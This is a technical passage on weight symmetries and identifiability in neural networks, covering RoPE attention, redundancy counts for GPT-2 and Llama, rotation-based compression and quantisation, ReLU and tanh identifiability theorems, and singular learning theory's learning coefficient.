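Attention as described so far does not use word order. The original transformer adds a position vector to each token vector before the first layer. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026) point out in *Functional Equivalence in Attention* that this only shifts the input, so every symmetry inside the heads still holds.

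Most current open models use rotary position encoding (RoPE) instead. RoPE groups the coordinates of each query and key into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. Different pairs turn at different speeds. The score then becomes qᵀR_Δ k, where R_Δ is a rotation that depends only on the distance Δ between the two tokens. After a change of basis M, it is

qᵀMᵀR_Δ M⁻ᵀk

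As *MeRoTune* (2026) shows, this equals the original score for all queries, keys and distances only if MᵀR_Δ M⁻ᵀ = R_Δ for every Δ.

Take one coordinate pair with q = (1, 0) and k = (0, 1), and let M double the first coordinate and halve the second. The new query is (2, 0) and the new key is (0, 2), so their inner product is still 0. But at a distance where RoPE turns the key by 90 degrees, M changes the score from −1 to −4. *MeRoTune* criticises an earlier model-merging method for ignoring this condition and so silently distorting how attention depends on distance.

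With RoPE, only two changes to each pair of coordinates still leave every output unchanged: rotating the query and key by the same fixed angle, and multiplying the query by a number while dividing the key by it. This leaves two free numbers per pair. A head of width 64 has 32 pairs, so its query-key freedom falls from 64² = 4,096 dimensions to 64. RoPE does not act on the values, so the value-output freedom stays at 4,096 dimensions.

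Tran and colleagues suggest that this helps explain RoPE's popularity, because a smaller symmetry group lets the same number of weights express more functions. The effect is modest. With a residual stream of 768 dimensions, such a head has 196,608 weights in its four matrices, and RoPE adds 4,032 independent directions, about 2% of that number, in which changing the weights changes the output. The extra functions are also useful only if they help with real text.

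Some models normalise each query and key before applying RoPE. *WUSH-KV* (2026) finds that, when the learned scales are typical and stay fixed, no continuous transformation of the queries and keys leaves the output unchanged. The only remaining option is to flip the signs of both coordinates in a RoPE pair, in the queries and keys together.

Grouped-query attention also reduces the redundancy. Several query heads share one set of keys and values, which saves memory when the model generates text. A change to the shared keys affects every query head in the group, so all of them need the same compensating matrix. Nguyen and Montúfar show that, without RoPE, a group has one free invertible matrix for its queries and keys and one for its values and outputs, however many heads it contains. With RoPE, the query-key matrix must also satisfy the condition above.

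### Counting the redundancy in GPT-2 small

GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has about 124 million parameters. It has 12 layers with 12 heads each, or 144 heads in all, and each head has width 64. It does not use RoPE or grouped queries, so each head has two free 64 × 64 matrices, M and N. That gives

144 × 2 × 64² = 1,179,648

continuous redundant directions, provided the heads' matrices have full rank. Wang and Wang (2026), in *Complete Characterization of Gauge Symmetries in Transformer Architectures*, likewise count over 1.1 million for a standard transformer with 110 million parameters.

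The total leaves out some smaller redundancies. The bias on a head's keys has no effect on the output, because it adds the same amount to all of a token's scores and cancels in the softmax. A change to the block's output bias can offset any change to the bias on the values, because the attention weights sum to 1. These two redundancies add 128 directions per head, or 18,432 in all. The softmax shift is also possible, although GPT-2 uses the same table of vectors for input tokens and unembeddings. Adding v to every vector in the table changes the input as well, but subtracting v from every position vector cancels that change.

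Sharing one table between the input vectors and the unembeddings rules out a general rotation of the residual stream. The rotation would require moving the learned scales of the last normalisation step into the unembeddings, which would also change the input vectors. With two separate tables, the rotation is possible and adds about 294,000 further directions in which the weights can change without changing any output.

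The 1,179,648 directions are just under 1% of the number of parameters, so the symmetries inside the heads reduce the dimension of the function family by about 1%. The Fisher information is therefore zero along at least 1,179,648 independent directions.

The matrices M and N mix all the rows or columns of the matrices they multiply, so none of the roughly 28 million weights in the attention matrices, which make up 23% of the model, is identifiable on its own. The 99% figure therefore doesn't mean that the function determines 99% of the individual weights. It also doesn't imply that the other 99% of directions matter much. Many of them could have effects too small to measure, and some settings may have extra redundancy that these symmetries don't cover.

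Each MLP layer in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons, which can be arranged in 3072! orders without changing the output, a number with 9,382 digits. The 12 heads in each attention block can likewise be arranged in 12!, or about 479 million, orders. These orderings don't add to the 1%, because a swap moves the weights to a separate point rather than along a continuous direction. *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* (2026) draws the same distinction and describes head permutations as mere relabelling. The number of orderings is also not evidence that good settings are easy to find, because a bad function has exactly as many reordered copies as a good one, as long as all the neurons and heads are distinct. Since the order is arbitrary, the 17th neuron in one trained model has no particular relation to the 17th in another, so researchers have to align two networks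 before comparing them neuron by neuron.

The totals are different for newer models. Meta's Llama 3 8B, released in 2024, has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions. Each layer has 8 groups of heads, and each head has width 128. Because the model stores its input vectors and unembeddings in separate tables, its residual stream can be rotated, and these rotations contribute about 8.4 million directions. The value-output pairs contribute 4.2 million. RoPE leaves only about 33,000 for the queries and keys. With the SwiGLU rescalings and the normalisation scales, the total is about 13.3 million, or 0.17% of the model's 8 billion parameters.

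### Using symmetries to compress models

These formulas hold exactly for real numbers, but only approximately on computers, which round. Wang and Wang transformed pretrained GPT-2 models with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters and found that the outputs stayed the same to machine precision. Transformations outside the symmetry group caused large errors. Kim rescaled pairs of matrices in a partly trained model with 123.8 million parameters. The validation loss barely changed at that point, but later training went differently.

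Engineers use the same equivalences to make models smaller. Ashkboos and colleagues rotate the residual stream so that its coordinates line up with the directions in which it varies most, which leaves the model's predictions unchanged. They then delete the coordinates that vary least, along with the matching rows and columns of the weight matrices. They removed up to 25% of Llama 2 70B's parameters while keeping 99% of its performance on tasks it had not been fine-tuned for. Because the rotation can differ between layers, the method adds a matrix to the residual path to convert from one basis to the next.

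A direction with little variation can still be important. In *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models*, Thrash, Chen and Kolouri (2026) also account for how strongly the output responds to each direction. When they pruned Llama 3.2 3B by 30%, the KL divergence from the original model's predictions was 0.94, compared with 1.58 for the earlier method. Choosing a better rotation therefore improves the compressed model, even though all rotations of the full model give the same outputs.

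Rotations also help with quantisation, which stores numbers with fewer bits. A 4-bit format has only 16 values, which must cover the whole range of the numbers, so one unusually large coordinate makes the rounding coarse for all the others. A rotation can spread a large coordinate across several smaller ones. For example, one rotation turns (8, 0, 0, 0) into (4, 4, 4, 4), which has the same length but half the maximum. *QuaRot* (2024) rotates models this way before converting them to 4 bits.

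*ThinQuant* (2026) learns the rotation from data. With 4-bit weights and activations, Llama 3.1 405B had a perplexity of 2.97 on a standard text corpus using this method, compared with 3.48 using a method based on QuaRot. Finding the rotation took just over two hours on a single processor.

The limits on these methods match the theory. *GaugeQuant* (2026) rotates the values in each head, with one rotation per group under grouped-query attention, but does not rotate the queries and keys because RoPE leaves too little freedom to be useful. It also notes that the weights can't fully absorb a rotation of the MLP's hidden values because of the activation function. *FPTQuant* (2025) transforms queries and keys, but only with matrices built from 2 × 2 blocks that commute with RoPE.

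## Whether the known symmetries are the only source of equal outputs

Known symmetries identify many weight settings that compute the same function, but there could be other weight settings with equal outputs that these symmetries don't account for. Completeness theorems give conditions under which a known symmetry connects any two settings with equal outputs. These conditions hold for almost all tanh networks, but many ReLU networks violate them.

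### Tanh networks

Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, trace the subject back to Sussmann, who studied networks with one hidden layer of tanh neurons in 1992. Such a network is minimal if no network with fewer hidden neurons computes the same function. Sussmann proved that two minimal networks that compute the same function differ only in the order of their neurons and in sign flips. A minimal network with three tanh neurons therefore has only the 48 equivalent settings counted earlier. A network is not minimal if some neuron has a constant input or an outgoing weight of zero, or if two neurons have the same input up to sign, since one neuron could then replace both.

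Complex numbers help explain why this is true. Suppose the input is a single number x. The neuron a·tanh(wx + b) is finite for every real x but becomes infinite at certain complex values of x, called poles. The poles nearest the real line have real part −b/w and lie at a distance of π/(2|w|) from it. Near such a pole x₀, the neuron behaves like (a/w)/(x − x₀). These facts determine a, w and b up to the sign flip, which reverses all three signs at once. In a sum of several neurons, the poles nearest the real line come from the neurons with the largest |w|. We can identify those neurons, subtract them and repeat with the rest.

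In 1994, Fefferman extended the result to tanh networks with any number of hidden layers. For generic weights, the function a network computes determines the number of layers, the number of neurons in each layer, and the weights, up to reordering neurons within a layer and flipping signs.

### How the folds of a ReLU function reveal its neurons

A ReLU network computes a function that is linear except along folds, where some neuron switches on or off. In the two-neuron classifier from the previous section, the neurons have inputs x₁ + 2x₂ − 1 and 3x₁ − x₂ − 3 and outgoing weights 1 and −0.5. The logit has a fold along each line where one of these inputs is zero. The position of each line gives that neuron's incoming weights and bias up to a common factor. Crossing the first line changes the gradient of the logit by 1·(1, 2), and crossing the second changes it by −0.5·(3, −1), or (−1.5, 0.5).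 The rescaling symmetry lets us choose the common factors, and once we do, these jumps determine the outgoing weights.

A fold does not show which side its neuron is active on. Because max(0, z) − max(0, −z) = z, reversing a neuron changes the function only by a linear term, which has no folds. Reversing several neurons leaves the function unchanged if their linear terms cancel. In this example they can't cancel, because (1, 2), (−1.5, 0.5) and their sum are all nonzero.

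Neurons in deeper layers have folds that bend. Suppose the first layer computes h₁ = max(0, x₁) and h₂ = max(0, x₂), and a second-layer neuron has the input 2h₁ + h₂ − 4. When x₁ and x₂ are both positive, its fold is the diagonal line 2x₁ + x₂ = 4. When x₁ is negative, h₁ is zero and the fold is the horizontal line x₂ = 4. The fold therefore bends at (0, 4), where it crosses the straight first-layer fold x₁ = 0. At such a crossing, the fold that bends belongs to the later layer, and the angle of the bend gives information about the weights between the layers.

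Rolnick and Kording turned this idea into a reconstruction algorithm in 2020. It requires that the folds be in general position and all visible in the output, and that each neuron's fold cross the folds of all neurons in the adjacent layers. Phuong and Lampert showed in the same year that, when no layer is wider than the one before it, some weight settings are determined by the function they compute, up to reordering and rescaling. Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick showed the same in *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks* (2023) for networks whose hidden layers are all at least as wide as the input. Grillo and Montúfar have now extended the result to every architecture with at least two inputs and at least two neurons in each hidden layer.

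These theorems are weaker than Fefferman's. They guarantee an open set of identifiable settings, which means that small enough changes to such a setting leave it identifiable. The set has positive volume but may be a small part of the parameter space.

Ramakrishnan (2026), in *A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks*, also found an error in the earlier work. The following two networks compute the same function:

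max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 2) + max(0, −x₁ − 1) + max(0, −x₂ − 1) − 6

max(0, −x₁ − x₂ + 2) + max(0, x₁ + 1) + max(0, x₂ + 1) − 10

Both give −6 at (0, 0) and −5 at (3, 0), for example. Every neuron in the second network is the reverse of one in the first. The linear terms cancel because (1, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1) sum to zero, and the output bias offsets the remaining constant. These networks satisfy the conditions of a lemma that Grigsby and colleagues used, but no reordering or positive rescaling of neurons turns one into the other. Grillo and Montúfar add a condition that excludes such cancellations, which occur only in a set of zero volume. Their theorem also covers the architectures that Grigsby and colleagues considered, provided there are at least two inputs, so the earlier conclusion still holds.

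### Hidden symmetries

Researchers call any redundancy in a ReLU network beyond reordering and positive rescaling a hidden symmetry. For one hidden layer, Ramakrishnan gives the complete list. A neuron may have an outgoing weight of zero, so its incoming weights don't affect the output. It may have incoming weights of zero, so it only adds a constant. Two neurons may have incoming weights and biases that are positive multiples of each other. If these are identical, only the sum of the neurons' outgoing weights matters, so outgoing weights of 2 and 3 have the same effect as 5 and 0. The last possibility is a cancellation like the one above. Together, these cases have zero volume, so almost every network with one hidden layer has no hidden symmetries.

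With more hidden layers, the set of weights with hidden symmetries can have positive volume. ReLU outputs are never negative, so a second-layer neuron such as max(0, −h₁ − 2h₂ − 1) always outputs zero. We can give this dead neuron any outgoing weights and any negative incoming weights without changing the network's output.

Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks*, fully classify generic networks with two hidden layers in which the first has at least two neurons and no more neurons than there are inputs. Such a network has a hidden symmetry exactly when at least one of these conditions holds in the second hidden layer:

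- Some neuron has only negative incoming weights and a negative bias, so it is dead.
- Some neuron has only positive incoming weights and a positive bias, so it is always active. We can then raise its bias and compensate in the output bias.
- All the weights from one first-layer neuron are positive, and all the other weights and all the biases are negative.

In the last case, the second layer keeps a first-layer fold from affecting the output. For example, let h₁ = max(0, x₁) and let the only second-layer neuron compute max(0, 2h₁ − h₂ − 4). This neuron can be active only when h₁ is above 2, so the fold at x₁ = 0 has no effect on the output. We can move the fold to x₁ = 1 by replacing h₁ with max(0, x₁ − 1) and changing the second-layer bias from −4 to −2. The output stays the same because the neuron's input is still 2x₁ − h₂ − 4 when x₁ is above 1, and the neuron still outputs zero when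 x₁ is below 1. With a matching change to the bias, the fold can be anywhere up to x₁ = 2.

This test depends only on the signs of the second-layer weights and biases. If each sign is positive or negative with equal probability, about 67% of generic settings are identifiable with three neurons in each hidden layer, and about 99% with ten in each. With ten neurons in the first hidden layer and a thousand in the second, only 38% are identifiable, because at least one of the thousand is much more likely to be dead or always active.

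Wider first layers allow other hidden symmetries. Grigsby and colleagues point out that two neurons in consecutive layers may never be active for the same input, in which case small changes to the weight between them generally don't change the network's output.

Removing unnecessary neurons doesn't always eliminate hidden symmetries. Grillo and Montúfar construct an open set of minimal ReLU networks that still have continuous hidden symmetries, whereas Sussmann's theorem rules these out for minimal tanh networks with one hidden layer. Checking a deep ReLU network two layers at a time also doesn't establish that the whole network is identifiable. Gegenfurtner and colleagues give three successive layers in which both adjacent pairs are identifiable but the combination of all three is not.

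### Functional dimension

Functional dimension is the number of independent ways in which small changes to the weights can change the function. For any finite list of inputs, we can find the rank of the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. The functional dimension is the highest rank that any list gives. For a yes/no classifier whose inputs cover the whole input space, it equals the rank of the Fisher information matrix.

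Each ReLU neuron has one rescaling, so the functional dimension is at most the number of parameters minus the number of hidden neurons. The two-neuron classifier has eight weights and a functional dimension of six. Grillo and Montúfar prove that some parameter settings reach this maximum in every architecture with at least two inputs and at least two neurons per hidden layer.

Zhao and colleagues note that functional dimension can vary even among ReLU weight settings that compute the same function. The crossed lines of the two-weight network are a simple case, since the predictions are the same all along them but the rank falls from 1 to 0 at the origin.

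Grigsby and colleagues estimated how often random settings reach the maximum by drawing 5,000 settings for each architecture from a standard distribution for initialising ReLU networks. The table gives the percentage with full functional dimension when the number of inputs equals the width of the hidden layers.

| Hidden layers | Width 5 | Width 10 | Width 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | 48% | 66% |
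| 5 | 1% | 3% | 5% |

Hidden symmetries thus became more common with depth and less common with width. But when the number of inputs stayed at 5 and only the hidden layers became wider, the percentage with full functional dimension fell slightly. The improvement in the table therefore seems to depend on the number of inputs. A possible explanation is that two folds are more likely to cross in a higher-dimensional space, while greater depth makes dead neurons and hidden folds more likely.

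It isn't clear which kinds of hidden symmetry were responsible. In some architectures, the functional dimensions clustered at values roughly one network width apart. A dead neuron should reduce the dimension by twice the width, and a pair of neurons that are never active together should reduce it by one, so neither explains the pattern.

The method can underestimate functional dimension, because a finite sample of inputs may miss small regions where a weight matters. Full functional dimension also doesn't rule out isolated equivalent weight settings, such as a network with reversed neurons. The networks were small and untrained, so the percentages may be very different after training.

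### Deep attention

Softmax attention has no folds, so it requires a different argument. Konda studies a stack of attention layers in which the weight of token b in the average for token a is proportional to exp(x_aᵀMx_b), where M is the layer's score matrix.

The query, key and value matrices can't be identifiable because of the symmetries of attention, so Konda asks whether certain combinations of them are. Multiplying all the vectors by a value matrix V before averaging gives the same result as doing so afterwards. We can therefore move every value matrix to the end of the network, where their product is a single matrix L. The second layer's scores then need an adjustment. If A is the product of its query and key matrices, the score between two vectors u and v is

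(Vu)ᵀA(Vv) = uᵀ(VᵀAV)v

where V is the first layer's value matrix, so the adjusted score matrix is VᵀAV. Treating every layer in this way gives the effective parameters, which are L and one score matrix M₁, M₂, … for each layer.

Konda proves that the function determines all the effective parameters exactly if L is not zero and no score matrix before the last is antisymmetric. (The zero matrix counts as antisymmetric.) These conditions exclude only a set of zero volume. The theorem proves a conjecture by Henry, Marchetti and Kohn for softmax and other smooth functions that have a power series.

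#### Recovering the score matrices

The proof starts with inputs in which every token has the same vector m. An average of identical vectors is the same vector, so every layer leaves m unchanged and the output is Lm. Varying m therefore determines L.

Next, take two tokens m + εz and m − εz, where ε is small. After a layer with score matrix M, these become

m + εz·tanh(ε(m + εz)ᵀMz) and m + εz·tanh(ε(m − εz)ᵀMz)

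For small ε, their average is approximately m + ε²(mᵀMz)z, and half their difference is approximately ε³(zᵀMz)z. The layer shifts the average by an amount of order ε² and reduces the gap between the tokens from order ε to order ε³. A second layer starts with this smaller gap, so it shifts the average by an amount of order ε⁶, and a third layer shifts it by an amount of order ε¹⁸.

This separation lets us recover the layers one at a time. The ε² term in the average output is (mᵀM₁z)Lz. Since we know L, we can find every entry of M₁ by varying m and z. We can then calculate the first layer's output exactly and subtract its contribution to the average. The largest remaining term is of order ε⁶ and determines M₂, and we repeat the process for the remaining layers.

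The same calculation shows which derivatives of the function at zero input contain information about each layer. The first layer's term contains m once and z twice, so it appears in the third derivatives. The second layer's term, (zᵀM₁z)²(mᵀM₂z)Lz, contains seven factors of m and z. Konda proves that, for softmax networks with one, two, three and four layers, the last score matrix first affects the derivatives at orders 3, 7, 19 and 55.

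#### When the tokens collapse

If M is antisymmetric, zᵀMz is zero for every z, and the two formulas above become identical. Both tokens then have the same vector, which is why input-output tests in the earlier three-layer example can't show whether the third score matrix is zero. M is still identifiable, because it affects the vector that the tokens share.

Three or more tokens can remain distinct under a nonzero antisymmetric score matrix if their vectors don't all lie on one line. A zero score matrix always makes all tokens identical, since each becomes the same unweighted average. For two layers and at least three tokens, the outputs determine both score matrices unless the first score matrix or L is zero. The problem is still open for deeper networks with several kinds of score matrix.

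### Identifiable but undetectable

Even when the theorem applies, measuring the later score matrices can be impossible in practice. Suppose each token is a single number, every score matrix is 1, and the inputs are 1.1 and 0.9.

| Layer | Half the gap before the layer | Shift in the average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.00099 | 9.9 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 3 | 9.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 9.5 × 10⁻¹⁹ |
| 4 | 9.1 × 10⁻²⁸ | 8.4 × 10⁻⁵⁵ |

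Standard double-precision arithmetic can't distinguish numbers near 1 that differ by less than about 10⁻¹⁶, so with these inputs a computer would give the same output if the third and fourth score matrices were zero. If the tokens are 2 and 0 instead, the third layer shifts the average by about 0.0086, which is easy to measure.

Different inputs help less when the scores are close to zero. Konda multiplied all the query and key matrices by a small number t and proved that, for a fixed set of inputs, the effects of small weight changes in layers one to four shrink in proportion to t, t⁵, t¹⁷ and t⁵³. A four-layer calculation agreed with these exponents to within 0.0023. Halving t makes the effects of small changes in the third layer about 131,000 times smaller. Estimating those weights equally well from noisy outputs would then take about 17 billion times as many observations, because Fisher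 information depends on the square of the effect. Because the effects shrink so quickly with depth, a calculation in ordinary arithmetic detected none of the last layer's 12 identifiable directions in Konda's three-layer experiment.

Similar problems can arise in MLPs. A ReLU neuron whose input never rises above −10 is dead because it always outputs 0. A GELU neuron with an input of −10 outputs about −8 × 10⁻²³, so its weights still affect the function, but no ordinary measurement would detect the effect.

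Konda relates such undetectable effects to safety arguments that infer a model's internal computation from tests of its behaviour. Such an argument needs both a theorem showing that the function determines the property in question and tests sensitive enough to measure it.

### What is known about full transformers

Konda's model has one attention head per layer, no MLPs, and no skip connections, which add each layer's input to its output. It also has no mask, so tokens can attend to later tokens too. Skip connections can keep the tokens distinct, and masks can change how fast they collapse, so the weak effects may be much less severe in real transformers.

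The proof also uses vectors that differ by arbitrarily small amounts, but a language model's user can only choose tokens from a finite vocabulary, each with a fixed vector. Two models could give the same outputs for every possible text but different outputs for other vectors, so text alone may determine less about the weights than the theorem suggests.

For other attention models, Konda cites algorithms that recover a single attention head, or a standard form of several heads, by querying the model with arbitrary vectors. But none of the theorems described here covers a complete transformer with several heads, masks, skip connections, normalisation and MLPs, so the earlier count of redundant directions in GPT-2 small is only a minimum.

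## How redundant weights affect the speed of learning

Classical statistics gives a simple formula for how fast a model learns. Suppose the family contains the true distribution, all d parameters are identifiable, and the Fisher information matrix I is invertible. With n examples, where n is much larger than d, the maximum likelihood estimate misses the true parameters by a random error δ with covariance of about I⁻¹/n. An error of δ costs about ½·δᵀIδ nats, so the expected excess loss is

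½·trace(I·I⁻¹)/n = d/(2n)

Each parameter contributes 1/(2n), whatever its role in the model. With 100 parameters and 10,000 examples, the expected excess loss is 0.005 nats.

This derivation fails for most neural networks because I⁻¹ does not exist. Only their predictions need to converge, not their weights.

If the Fisher matrix has the same rank r at all weight settings near the best ones, the formula can be corrected by replacing d with r, because only r combinations of the weights affect the predictions there. In the two-weight network with a true product of 6, r is 1, so the expected excess loss is 1/(2n) instead of 1/n. For GPT-2 small, this correction makes little difference, because the known continuous symmetries account for only about 1% of the parameters.

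The repair doesn't work if the rank at a best setting is lower than at nearby settings, as it is at the origin of the two-weight network. Using r = 0 there would imply that the model has nothing to learn.

### The volume of near-optimal weights

Singular learning theory, developed by the statistician Sumio Watanabe, covers these cases. A model is singular if its parameters are not identifiable or its Fisher matrix is not invertible at some parameter values. Watanabe's *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics* (2022) reviews two decades of results.

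The theory measures how much of the parameter space gives nearly optimal predictions. Let K(θ) be the expected loss at θ minus the lowest expected loss in the family. Let V(ε) be the volume of the settings for which K(θ) is below ε. (A prior, which is a probability density over the weights, determines how much each region counts. With a uniform prior, this is ordinary volume.) As ε shrinks,

V(ε) ≈ c·ε^λ·(ln(1/ε))^(m−1)

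where c is a constant. The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, and the positive whole number m is its multiplicity.

In a regular model, K curves upwards in all d directions. The settings with K below ε form an ellipsoid whose width in every direction is proportional to √ε, so its volume is proportional to ε^(d/2). This gives λ = d/2 and m = 1, with each direction contributing 1/2 to λ. A direction that never affects the loss contributes 0, and a direction in which the loss rises as the fourth power contributes 1/4. For example, the normal distribution with mean θ² and variance 1 has K = θ⁴/2 when the true mean is 0, so its learning coefficient λ is 1/4.

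Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, interpret λ as an amount of information. Halving a small tolerance ε for excess loss multiplies the volume of weight settings within that tolerance by about 2^(−λ), so λ is the number of extra bits needed to specify a setting that meets the halved tolerance.

### The two-weight network when ab = 0

If the truth is a fair coin, the best settings of the two-weight network are the crossed lines where ab = 0. Near them, K is approximately a²b² times a constant, which doesn't affect λ, so we can use (ab)² instead. We take a and b between 0 and 1 and write s for √ε. The condition (ab)² < ε then means ab < s. For a below s, every b satisfies this condition, and for larger a, b must be below s/a. The total area is

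s + s·ln(1/s) = √ε·(1 + ½·ln(1/ε))

At ε = 0.0001, this is about 0.056, so if we choose a and b at random, their product is below 0.01 about 5.6% of the time. For the bowl a² + b², the corresponding region is a quarter disc with area πε/4, or about 0.000079, roughly 700 times smaller. The table adds two other loss functions on the same square.

| Excess loss | Area at ε = 0.0001 | Area at ε = 0.000001 | λ | m |
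|---|---|---|---|---|
| a² + b² | 0.000079 | 0.00000079 | 1 | 1 |
| (a − b)² | 0.020 | 0.0020 | 1/2 | 1 |
| a²b² | 0.056 | 0.0079 | 1/2 | 2 |
| a²b⁴ | 0.19 | 0.062 | 1/4 | 1 |

The two-weight network therefore has λ = 1/2 at the crossing, although counting its weights would suggest 1. It also has λ = 1/2 on the hyperbola ab = 6. The crossing differs only in its multiplicity, which is 2 instead of 1 and adds the logarithm to the area formula.

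Watanabe's general method replaces the weights with new coordinates u₁, u₂, … in which K is a product of powers, u₁^(2k₁)·u₂^(2k₂)·…, possibly times a positive function. Heisuke Hironaka's 1964 theorem guarantees that such coordinates exist. The change of coordinates also multiplies the volume element by powers |u₁|^(h₁)·|u₂|^(h₂)·…. The learning coefficient is the smallest value of (hⱼ + 1)/(2kⱼ), and m is the number of coordinates that attain it.

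The function a²b² already has this form, with both k's equal to 1 and both h's equal to 0, so each coordinate gives 1/2. The bowl a² + b² does not have this form, but substituting a = u and b = uv turns it into u²(1 + v²) and multiplies the area element by |u|. Then k = 1 and h = 1 for u, so λ = 1.

### From volume to expected loss

The volume determines how fast a Bayesian learner improves. The learner starts with a prior distribution over weight settings and multiplies the density of each setting by the probability that the setting gave to the observed data. It rescales the result to get the posterior distribution. It then predicts by averaging all the settings' predictions, weighted by the posterior.

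The free energy Fₙ is the negative logarithm of the probability that the prior-weighted average of all the settings gives to the whole data set. Watanabe's main formula is

Fₙ = n·Lₙ(θ₀) + λ·ln n − (m−1)·ln ln n + a bounded random term

where θ₀ is a best setting and Lₙ is the average log-loss on the sample. The terms with λ and m come from the volume. After n examples, a setting with K well above 1/n has given the data a much lower probability than θ₀ has, so it contributes little. The settings with K below about 1/n have a volume of roughly n^(−λ)·(ln n)^(m−1), and the negative logarithm of this gives the two terms.

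By the chain rule of probability, Fₙ is also the learner's total log-loss if it predicts the examples one at a time and updates after each. The expected loss on the next example is therefore the expected increase from Fₙ to Fₙ₊₁. Since λ·ln(n+1) − λ·ln n is about λ/n, we get

expected excess loss ≈ λ/n

A regular model has λ = d/2, so its expected excess loss is the classical d/(2n). For a model with 100 parameters and 10,000 examples, that is 0.005 nats. A singular model of the same size with λ = 20 has an expected excess loss of only 0.002 nats. This could help explain why adding parameters needn't slow learning down. In networks without activation functions, for instance, λ stays bounded no matter how many layers we add.

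The benefit of redundant weights depends on averaging predictions over many weight settings. Maximum likelihood selects a single setting, and when many are equally good, it can select the one that best fits chance fluctuations in the data. Watanabe concludes that this makes Bayesian prediction better than maximum likelihood in singular models.

These results need several assumptions:

- The examples are independent draws from the true distribution.
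- The allowed weights form a closed and bounded set, and the loss is an analytic function of them, which means that a power series describes it near every point.
- All the best settings make the same predictions, and the prior is positive near at least some of them.
- The log-ratio ln(p(y|x,θ₀)/p(y|x,θ)) has a mean square of at most a constant times K(θ). Watanabe calls this relatively finite variance.

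The last assumption holds if the family contains the true distribution or the model is regular. It can fail if the model is both misspecified and singular, as presumably every language model is. ReLU networks also generally violate the smoothness assumption, because their functions have kinks. Applying λ/n to a large language model therefore extrapolates beyond the theorem.

### Symmetry and degeneracy

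We get a setting's local learning coefficient, λ, by measuring volume only in a small region around that setting. Lau and colleagues prove that a smooth, invertible change of variables leaves λ unchanged. Swapping two neurons or rescaling one is such a change, so settings related by these symmetries have the same λ. Their curvature can differ, as it does along the hyperbola ab = 6, where λ is 1/2 everywhere.

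A symmetry that applies to every setting of the weights can't favour one function over another. The redundant directions in GPT-2 small's attention heads lower λ by up to half their number compared with a plain parameter count, but they do so at every setting where the heads' matrices have full rank. Reordering neurons doesn't change λ.

Other redundancy depends on the function that the network has learned. Consider the four-weight network

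f(x) = a₁·tanh(b₁x) + a₂·tanh(b₂x)

If the true function needs two different neurons, every small change to the weights alters f, so λ = 2. If it needs only one neuron, the second can have a₂ = 0. Then changing b₂ has no effect on f, so λ is generally 3/2. λ is lower still at special settings, such as where b₂ also equals b₁. A Bayesian learner therefore learns the simpler function from fewer examples, even though the network is the same size. Researchers call this kind of redundancy degeneracy.

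Degeneracy can also determine which of several solutions the posterior favours. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, give the formula for two solutions A and B:

ln(odds of A over B) ≈ n·(L_B − L_A) + (λ_B − λ_A)·ln n

Suppose both solutions have the same loss and A's learning coefficient is lower by 1. After 10,000 examples, the posterior odds favour A by about 10,000 to 1, apart from constant and logarithmic factors. If A has a higher loss, its advantage is temporary because the loss term grows faster. For example, if A's loss is 0.01 nats higher and its learning coefficient is 10 lower, the posterior starts to favour B after about 9,100 examples.

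Wang and Murfet tried to control this choice. They trained transformers to classify strings of brackets, using data that two rules fit perfectly. One rule checks that the brackets are properly nested, and the other only that the numbers of opening and closing brackets are equal. They estimated how each training example affected the learning coefficient of each solution, then reweighted the data to raise the coefficient of the rule they didn't want. This shifted the proportion of trained models that used each rule. The result supports the theory, but it doesn't isolate the learning coefficient as the cause, because reweighting the data also changes the training path.

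### Estimating λ by sampling

Nobody can calculate λ exactly for a typical trained network. Lau and colleagues estimate it by sampling weights near the trained setting θ* and measuring how much the loss rises. The density of the samples is proportional to

exp(−t·Lₙ(θ) − ½γ·‖θ − θ*‖²), with t = n/ln n

The first term favours weights with low loss, and the second keeps the samples near θ*. The estimate is

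λ̂ = t·(average of Lₙ over the samples − Lₙ(θ*))

This works because of the volume law. If the volume with excess loss below ε is proportional to ε^λ, then the samples' excess losses have a density proportional to ε^(λ−1)·e^(−tε). This distribution has mean λ/t, so multiplying the average excess loss by t gives an estimate of λ. With 10,000 examples, t is about 1,086, so an average excess loss of 0.05 nats gives an estimate of 54. The method follows Watanabe's earlier estimator of the free energy, which doesn't require knowing the true distribution and is described in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (2012).

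Lau and colleagues draw the samples using stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). Each step moves the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the loss on a small batch of data, pulls them back towards θ* and adds random noise. A step takes about as much computation as an ordinary training step.

They tested the method on networks without activation functions, for which a formula gives the true λ. The estimates were accurate for networks with up to 100 million parameters. They also trained ResNet18, an image classifier, with different settings. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all gave lower estimates of λ and higher test accuracy. No one knows the true λ of this network, so only comparisons between the estimates are meaningful. The correlation doesn't show that a lower λ caused the higher accuracy.

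The estimate depends on choices that the theory doesn't settle. According to *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025), the pull γ should be weak enough for the samples to cover the region around the minimum, but strong enough to keep them out of neighbouring minima. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) notes that SGLD estimates probably have a bias that depends on the step size, and that the size of this bias is an open problem.

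### A test on Pythia-1B

We might expect a task to tightly constrain the weights of the network components that are important for it. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, tested this on Pythia-1B, a language model with public checkpoints from throughout its training. The task was to predict the closing bracket in strings of nested brackets. They examined all 144 components (128 attention heads and 16 MLPs) at 154 checkpoints.

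They measured each component's causal effect and Fisher trace. The causal effect is the KL divergence between the model's normal predictions and its predictions with the component's output set to zero. The Fisher trace is the sum of the diagonal entries of the component's Fisher matrix. It measures how strongly the predictions respond when the component's weights move slightly in random directions.

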